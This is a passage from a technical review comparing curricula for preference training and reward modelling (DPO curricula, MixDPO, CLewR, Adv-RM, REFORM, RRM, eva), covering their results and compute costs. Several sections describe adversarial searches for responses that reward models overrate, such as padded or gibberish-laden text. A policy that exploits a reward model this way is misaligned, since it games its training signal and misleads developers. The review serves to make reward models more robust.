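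The diagonal paths visit cells in order of the sum of the two levels, so the total difficulty never falls. On the other two paths, it falls whenever they finish a row or column, for example from 1-3 to 2-1. Li and Zhang relate the advantage of the diagonal to DPO's gradient, which is a weight multiplied by a direction. In their analysis, the closeness of the responses mainly affects how much the weight varies, and prompt complexity mainly affects how much the direction varies. A diagonal path raises both gradually.

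The diagonal paths beat the row and column paths by 1.3 to 2.4 points on both datasets. The choice between the two diagonals seems to matter much less. Breaking ties in favour of clearer pairs scored 0.7 points higher on UltraFeedback and 0.4 points lower on OpenAssistant. The researchers suggest that OpenAssistant's human labels may be noisier, which would make prompt complexity a more reliable guide, but both differences are within the variation between runs.

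GPT-4 or a version of it supplied UltraFeedback's ratings and also judged many of the results, so a shared bias could have inflated the gains. Replacing GPT-4's ratings with scores from an open reward model lowered the Arena-Hard result only from 41.2% to 40.8%. In a blind test on 300 prompts, three human judges preferred the diagonal curriculum's responses in 58.3% of comparisons and ordinary DPO's in 27.0%. The gain over ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard was 4.7 points with a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 6.0 points with the smaller model.

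When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels at random, the curriculum's score on MT-Bench fell by 0.30 points out of 10, compared with 0.47 for ordinary DPO. They attribute the smaller drop to the curriculum filtering out noise, but flipping a label doesn't change the size of the score gap, so random flips are just as common in the early stages as in the late ones. The curriculum may be more robust for some other reason, such as its updates to DPO's starting point. Random flips also differ from real labelling errors, which are probably more common among close pairs.

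### Restarting the sequence

A model trained in separate stages may forget what it learned in the early ones. Bengio and colleagues define a curriculum as keeping the easy examples throughout, but Curriculum-RLAIF and Curri-DPO replace each stage's pairs with the next stage's. The diagonal curriculum adds some pairs from the previous cell to each stage, equal in number to 20% of the current cell. Without this overlap, its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 41.2% to 39.8%.

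Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu (2026), in *CLewR*, address forgetting by repeating the same easy-to-hard sequence in every pass over the data, so the model returns to the easiest pairs after finishing the hardest. They work on machine translation, where a preference pair consists of a better and a worse translation of the same sentence. They score the similarity of the two translations on three standard metrics, average the scores, and treat the least similar pairs as the easiest.

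Dragomir and colleagues tested a curriculum with several preference-training methods and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with the same method without a curriculum, results improved significantly in 13 of the 20 combinations, did not change significantly in 4 and got worse in 3. For example, on translation from six Romance languages into English, Gemma2-9B trained with a method called CPO had a BLEU score of 40.3 with the curriculum and 36.4 without it. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

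CLewR usually improved results with CPO and a related method called ARPO, but not with a DPO variant called DPOP. Dragomir and colleagues suspect that the signal from close pairs is weaker in DPOP because it subtracts the starting model's margin from the policy's. CLewR's gains may therefore not carry over to the DPO curricula above, although those curricula had clear gains on chat tasks.

The evidence that restarting prevents forgetting is indirect. Better translations don't show whether the model remembers the easy pairs, and most of the comparisons are with training that has no curriculum, so they can't separate the effect of restarting from the effect of the order. The comparison with Curri-DPO, which also uses a curriculum, comes closer to separating them. CLewR scored significantly higher on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, with two of the three general-purpose models,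 but Curri-DPO had higher BLEU scores with the third, Llama3.1.

The fourth model, GemmaX2-9B, was already specialised in translation and was trained for only one pass, so its curriculum never restarted. Its gains were smaller and less consistent. This may be because restarting the curriculum helps, but a model that already translates well also has less to gain from any curriculum.

### Should developers drop the hardest pairs?

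All of these curricula eventually use their hardest pairs. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues argue that developers should leave out pairs that exceed the model's capacity. Their models did best when trained on only the easiest part of the data, though the larger model could use more of the data. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that hard pairs are useful but that DPO is the wrong way to train on them.

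Pang and colleagues first confirmed that hard pairs hurt training. They divided UltraFeedback into three difficulty levels by rating gap and trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Policies trained on harder pairs had lower win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and their implicit margins grew less during training.

They attribute this partly to likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so it can fall even if the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the preferred response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3. The margin rises by 2β and the loss falls, but the preferred response is about 37% as likely as before. The risk is greater when the responses are nearly identical, because lowering the probability of the rejected one also affects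 the wording they share.

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, first trains on the easier pairs with DPO. It then uses the pairs with a rating gap below 0.5 for supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy imitates the preferred response. UltraFeedback has 7,387 such pairs, about 12% of the dataset. Imitation directly raises the probability of the preferred response, so displacement can't occur in this stage. Pang and colleagues report consistent gains over DPO and several of its variants on three benchmarks, using LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

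According to both positions, DPO on the hardest pairs does harm. They differ only on whether the preferred responses in those pairs are still worth learning from. MixDPO's imitation stage uses the preferred responses without the rejected ones, so it no longer treats the pairs as comparisons.

MixDPO's results suggest that imitating the good responses from hard pairs helps, but not necessarily because the pairs are hard. Pang and colleagues note that the imitation stage counteracts DPO's tendency towards long responses, which probably contributed to the especially large gain in the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Imitating good responses from easy pairs might have the same effect. Comparing imitation on hard pairs with imitation on an equal number of responses from easy pairs would show whether the hard pairs add anything.

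The two groups also define "hard" differently. Gao, Li and colleagues use the loss on a pair under models that haven't trained on it, while Pang and colleagues use the rating gap. The table applies both measures to the four kinds of pair from the earlier Moon example. Its values are invented, and in the last row the rater made the mistake.

| Pair | Rating gap | Loss before training on the pair | Dropping high-loss pairs | MixDPO |
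|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.0 | 0.05 | Keep | DPO, early |
| Ambiguous | 0.2 | 0.60 | Depends on the cutoff | Imitate the preferred response |
| Adversarial | 3.0 | 3.05 | Drop | DPO, early |
| Mislabelled | 3.0 | 3.05 | Drop | DPO, early |

The methods differ most on adversarial and mislabelled pairs. A loss-based filter removes both, while MixDPO treats both as easy and trains on them early, so it keeps the useful corrections along with the errors. The experiments on ordinary datasets don't show which approach would be better for pairs that a generator made adversarial on purpose.

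The case for keeping ambiguous pairs may be stronger when training a separate reward model. A reward model outputs scores, not text, so likelihood displacement isn't a problem, although wrong labels still are. Lin and colleagues tested RLCD, which trains the reward model only on contrastive pairs. For LLaMA-3-8B, its win rates were 2 to 4 points lower than those of conventional RLAIF, which uses only random pairs. However, the contrastive pairs consist entirely of guided responses, whose unusual style may have contributed to the lower win rates.

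## Does an adversarial curriculum beat a hand-built one?

None of the studies of Adv-RM, REFORM, eva or Curriculum-RLAIF compares an adversarial curriculum with a hand-built one using equal amounts of data and compute. Lin and colleagues come closest, having built several curricula from the same pairs and got similar results, but the alternatives to their fixed stages only sorted existing pairs and did not generate new ones. The other evidence comes from narrower comparisons between a targeted search and a simpler rule for choosing or writing training material.

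The two approaches may also correct different weaknesses. Lin and colleagues' reward model improved at every level of annotator confidence, but most at the two lowest levels they tested, where many pairs are ambiguous. Adv-RM searches for clearly bad responses that receive high scores. The hand-built curriculum could therefore do better on a test of ambiguous pairs, and the adversarial one in a long run of policy training.

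### Adversarial responses or off-topic ones?

The most useful comparison for Adv-RM is with RRM, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024. RRM adds pairs by a fixed rule, matching a preferred response to the current prompt with a rejected response to a different prompt. For the Moon question, the rejected response might be an answer about baking bread that is just as long and polished as the one about the Moon, so the reward model can't rank such pairs reliably by length or polish. With RRM, developers don't need to know which surface features their reward model rewards, and the labels are almost certainly correct.

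*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* tested whether off-topic responses fool an ordinary reward model in a synthetic experiment. None did, on either 128 training prompts or 128 held-out ones. RRM, which trains on such responses, was still a strong baseline, so pairs that a conventional reward model already ranks correctly can still make a new one more robust.

Adv-RM did better than RRM in the experiments with human preference data. Two language models and a separate reward model scored the policies during training, and the Adv-RM policy was much more stable. In the synthetic experiment, Adv-RM matched or beat every baseline, including RRM, but its advantage in peak gold reward was small. The researchers consider the methods complementary, and a developer could add both kinds of pair to the same dataset.

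The two methods used different resources in this comparison. The researchers tried RRM with two, three and five times as many added pairs as original ones, while Adv-RM added only about 1,000 pairs per round but had to train an adversarial policy to find them. Adv-RM's advantage shows that targeted pairs can help more than a larger number of off-topic ones, but it doesn't show that the improvement justifies the extra computing.

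The RewardBench results don't show which curriculum is better, because the researchers report scores only for Adv-RM (83.99) and conventional training (83.29). Adv-RM was more accurate on hard chat comparisons and reasoning (90.7% versus 89.4% for reasoning), but slightly less accurate on safety (85.1% versus 85.4%).

Pathmanathan and Huang also compared REFORM with RRM. REFORM's reward models were more robust on average across four changes to the text (added length, capitals, repetition and misspellings), but they were not more robust to capitals. On the helpful and harmless dialogues, REFORM trained on 46,790 pairs and RRM on 340,296, eight times the size of the original dataset. RRM added 70 times as many pairs to that dataset as REFORM did.

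The number of pairs is a poor measure of how much computing each method needs, however. At each step, REFORM scores five possible next tokens, so a variant of 200 tokens needs 1,000 scores. At that length, the 4,253 added variants would need about 4.3 million scores, mostly for unfinished responses. RRM's added pairs contain about 600,000 responses, and training on a response takes roughly three times as much computing as scoring it. If REFORM's code rescored each unfinished response from the beginning, its scoring would take about as much computing as RRM's training on the added pairs. Reusing earlier calculations would greatly reduce the computing for REFORM's scoring, but REFORM also needs two policies to write the variants.

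### Does a search find errors that people wouldn't guess?

A designer can also list features that might mislead a reward model and have a language model rewrite responses to change those features. Compared with this method, called attribute prompting, and with random changes to the text, REFORM's search was clearly better only at finding good responses that the reward model underrates.

One possible reason the search had no clear advantage with overrated responses is that designers already know several ways to raise a bad response's score, such as making it longer or more polite. Lowering a good response's score without making the response worse may depend more on the quirks of the particular reward model.

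This is a weak result for adversarial search as a defence against reward exploitation, which depends on responses that the reward model overrates. But each method got only one attempt per test example because of the cost, and the comparison measured only how well the methods find errors. It doesn't show whether a reward model trained on attribute-prompted pairs would be more or less robust than one trained on REFORM's pairs. Adv-RM also searches more freely because it trains a policy to write whole responses, so it can find faults that no designer would list, such as gibberish in the middle of a long text.

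### Choosing prompts by regret

eva allows a more direct test of adaptation. Ye and colleagues kept the rewriting instructions the same and changed only how the creator chose prompts to rewrite. Uniform choice is close to a hand-built curriculum, since fixed instructions make the prompts harder and the policy's performance plays no part. The other rules all use the reward model's scores for the current policy's responses. The table shows win rates after a second round of DPO. The first round ended at 51.6% on Arena-Hard and 55.01% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

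| Prompts most likely to be chosen | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 57.5% | 53.43% |
| Highest average score | 58.5% | 55.01% |
| Lowest average score | 56.7% | 55.04% |
| Largest variance in scores | 54.8% | 54.58% |
| Largest gap between best and second-best | 60.0% | 55.96% |
| Largest gap between best and average | 60.0% | 56.01% |
| Largest gap between best and worst (eva's default) | 60.1% | 55.35% |

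The three rules based on the best response scored highest on both benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, the default rule beat uniform choice by only 2.6 points, which could be partly chance. Uniform choice alone produced 5.9 of the 8.5 points gained in the second round.

Choosing prompts by variance did worse than choosing them at random on Arena-Hard, although it did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2.0. The Arena-Hard result is odd because variance, like the default rule, measures how much the scores differ. Ye and colleagues found that most prompts had very low variance and that variance correlated only weakly with their own measure. Variance also squares the differences between scores, which probably makes this worse. If one prompt's scores are three times as spread out as another's, variance makes it nine times as likely to be chosen, compared with three times under the default rule. The creator may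 then draw too heavily on a few prompts, including some with noisy scores.

The fixed rewriting instructions mattered about as much as the choice of prompts. With eva's default selection, four sets of instructions gave win rates from 57.2% to 60.6% on Arena-Hard. The best set asked for more complex prompts. A developer might therefore gain as much from better instructions, written once by hand, as from measuring regret in every round.

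### What the methods cost

For Adv-RM, the researchers report 224 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors for conventional RLHF and 672 for two rounds of their method. They don't itemise the larger figure, but the times they give for each step fit it:

| Step | GPU-hours each time | Conventional RLHF | Adv-RM, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a reward model | 4 hours × 8 GPUs = 32 | 1 × 32 = 32 | 3 × 32 = 96 |
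| Train an adversarial policy | 12 hours × 16 GPUs = 192 | – | 2 × 192 = 384 |
| Train the final policy | 12 hours × 16 GPUs = 192 | 1 × 192 = 192 | 1 × 192 = 192 |
| Total | | 224 | 672 |

Most of the additional 448 hours go to the adversarial policies. On this breakdown, the total leaves out the second reward model, which would add 32 hours if the developer had to train it. RRM would need about 384 hours even if it added five pairs for every original one, assuming training time grows in proportion to the data. A fair test would let RRM or conventional RLHF use the remaining hours, for example to train a larger reward model.

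Curriculum-RLAIF reduces the compute needed to prepare data, because only a quarter of its pairs need a labeller. Lin and colleagues express this compute as the number of pairs multiplied by the size of the model that processes them, with further factors for text length and type of task. The table applies this formula to a 70-billion-parameter labeller, an 8-billion-parameter reward model in training and a 70-billion-parameter outside reward model. It assumes that labelling a pair takes as much compute per parameter as scoring it. Each unit is one pass over the whole dataset by a model with a billion parameters.

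| Method | Labelling | Measuring difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional RLAIF | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Curriculum-RLAIF | 17.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Sorting with the reward model in training | 17.5 | 18 | 35.5 |
| Sorting with the outside reward model | 17.5 | 70 | 87.5 |

In practice, labelling takes more work than scoring, because the labeller writes out its reasons and sees each pair in both orders, so the advantage over conventional RLAIF would be larger in absolute terms. The figures exclude generating the responses and training the models, so they can't be compared directly with Adv-RM's GPU-hours. Still, Adv-RM triples the compute for the whole process, while Curriculum-RLAIF reduces the work in one part of it.

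Lin and colleagues write that the computation needed to sort pairs with the reward model being trained grows exponentially as the stages get finer, but their formula implies slower growth. With k equal stages, the rescoring takes (k + 1)/2 − 1/k passes over the data, which is 2.25 for four stages and 5.4 for ten. They suggest sorting only within small sets of pairs that their fixed method has already built, which would keep some of the adaptation with less computation.

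Neither Curriculum-RLAIF nor eva seems to damage other skills. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, LLaMA-3-8B scored 68.2% before training, 66.8% after conventional RLAIF and 68.3% after Curriculum-RLAIF. The policy trained with DPO and eva scored 53.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, compared with 52.6% before the eva round.

### Harder pairs or a better order?

A curriculum can help through the pairs it contains or the order in which the model sees them. Adv-RM's gains are evidence that the choice of pairs helps, because each new reward model trains on the old and new pairs together, with no planned order. The second round's search targets a more robust reward model, so its pairs may be harder, but the final reward model doesn't train on easy pairs before hard ones. REFORM also retrains on pooled data.

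An adversarial pair isn't especially hard for a new reward model at the start of training. The pair exposes a bias that the previous reward model had learned, such as a preference for length, and the new model hasn't learned it yet. The new model's margins are close to zero on both easy and adversarial pairs, so every pair has a weight of about 0.5. As the model learns from ordinary pairs to favour length, its margins on the adversarial pairs fall and their weights rise, which slows the growth of the bias.

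A very simple reward model shows the effect. Suppose it gives the longer response a bonus w and considers nothing else. If the longer response is preferred in a share s of the pairs, the ranking loss is lowest when σ(w) = s, so

w = log[s / (1 − s)].

With 9,000 ordinary pairs and s = 70%, w is 0.85. Adding 1,000 adversarial pairs in which the longer response is always worse lowers s to 63% and w to 0.53, which removes more than a third of the bonus. The formula depends only on s, so the order of the pairs makes no difference if training runs until the loss is as low as possible. Training for a real reward model usually stops much earlier, and the model could settle into many different solutions, so order may matter more.

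The same model may explain why RRM needs so many pairs. Off-topic responses are longer about half the time, so adding them pulls s towards 50% and also shrinks the bonus. But a real reward model soon learns to recognise off-topic responses. The margins on those pairs then become large and their weights fall to almost zero, whereas an adversarial pair keeps its weight as long as the bias persists. After that, the off-topic pairs do little to limit the preference for length.

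Ye and colleagues provide a rough test of whether prompt order matters. They trained one policy on the original prompts and then on the rewritten ones, and another from the starting model on both sets together. The policy trained in sequence won 60.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 59.8% for the one trained on both sets together. That difference is far too small to show that training on the original prompts first helps, although training in sequence also did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2.0 (55.35% against 54.59%).

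The evidence that order matters comes from hand-built curricula. Shuffling the stages of Curriculum-RLAIF lowered scores by 6 to 8 points across the three models, and random stages removed the gains of the diagonal DPO curriculum. These findings are compatible with the results for Adv-RM and eva. Hand-built curricula mostly put ambiguous pairs last, which may help because the labels on those pairs are unreliable. There is less reason to delay adversarial pairs that differ clearly in quality, provided their labels are right.

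Presenting adversarial pairs from easy to hard would require training the same reward model through successive rounds. APO's version of this failed in the third round, and REFORM's reward model lost most of its accuracy when it trained further on the new pairs alone. GAD kept one discriminator throughout, but updated it on every batch. A developer who wanted to test whether the order of pairs matters would probably have to keep mixing in ordinary pairs to prevent forgetting.

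### When people write the harder examples

Before these methods, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) had people do the generator's work. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Each writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and tried to write a statement that fitted the label but that the current model would misclassify. If the passage said that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, the writer might offer "Part of the Moon is always dark" as a statement that follows. When the model misclassified a statement, other people checked its label.

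The researchers ran three rounds, using examples from earlier rounds to train the models that writers faced later, and produced a training set of more than 160,000 examples. This curriculum is partly hand-built and partly adversarial, since people made the examples difficult and labeled them, but the current model's mistakes determined which statements succeeded. If another person checks the label, a writer can't earn a reward by exploiting an automatic certifier, although both people can still make the same mistake.

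Adversarial NLI doesn't isolate the effect of order either. The later rounds used stronger models, the third round added new kinds of text, and the researchers trained their final models on data from the rounds combined.

The method is also expensive. Adv-RM used an additional 448 GPU-hours to produce about 2,000 training pairs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is about 45 cents per pair, probably less than paying one person to write a difficult response and another to check it. But people could write responses with varied faults from the start, whereas Adv-RM's policies got worse when the researchers added more of its repetitive pairs.

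### An experiment that would settle more

The table compares six of the methods. In each case the source of the labels largely determines how the method fails.

| Method | Source of difficulty | Source of labels | Adapts to | Main extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum-RLAIF | Instructions to write well or badly | The instructions, and a language model for the last stage | Nothing | Writing guided responses | The reward model recognises guided text |
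| RRM | Responses to other prompts | The rule itself | Nothing | Training on several times as many pairs | The added pairs soon become easy |
| Adversarial NLI | People trying to fool a model | The writers, with checks by other people | The model in each round | Human time | Writers repeat the same tricks |
| REFORM | Tokens chosen using the reward model's scores | The original pair | The reward model, once | Two policies and many reward scores | A variant changes in quality, so its label is wrong |
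| Adv-RM | A policy trained to make two reward models disagree | The second reward model | The reward model in each round | 448 GPU-hours for two rounds | The search misses errors that both reward models share |
| eva | Rewrites of prompts with widely differing scores | A fixed reward model | The policy in each round | Rewriting prompts and scoring six responses to each | Training reinforces the reward model's mistakes |

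A two-by-two experiment could separate the effect of the pairs' content from the effect of their order. Half of the reward models would train on adversarial pairs and the other half on static pairs, written by fixed rules such as padding a wrong answer or taking a response from another prompt. Within each half, some models would train on the added pairs from easy to hard and others in shuffled order. Every model would start from the same ordinary data, which would stay in the training mix throughout.

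Researchers should shuffle individual pairs, not whole stages, and score difficulty with the same reference reward model in all four versions. To equalise compute, they could use as many GPU-hours as the adversarial search takes to generate many more static pairs, then keep the most varied ones.

A gold reward model would label all the pairs and judge the policies trained against each reward model. Researchers would record the gold reward at its peak and again after a long, fixed amount of training, because Adv-RM's advantage appeared mainly later. Suppose the later results, with the starting policy at zero, were as follows:

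| | Easy to hard | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pairs | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| Static pairs | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.0 | |

Adversarial content would then add 0.3 on average and ordering 0.2. But ordering would add only 0.1 to adversarial pairs, compared with 0.3 to static ones, so a developer who already had adversarial pairs would gain little from sorting them. Detecting this 0.2 difference between the two ordering effects would take many runs. With three runs of each version and a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.12.

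Two additions would make the results more useful. The first is to train a reward model on adversarial pairs made for a different reward model. These pairs would have the same style and require the same resources to produce, but they wouldn't target the trained model's own errors, so the comparison would show how much adaptation matters. The second is to repeat the experiment with labels from an ordinary certifier, such as Adv-RM's second reward model. The gold model's perfect labels favour the adversarial pairs because they leave no labelling errors for a generator to exploit.
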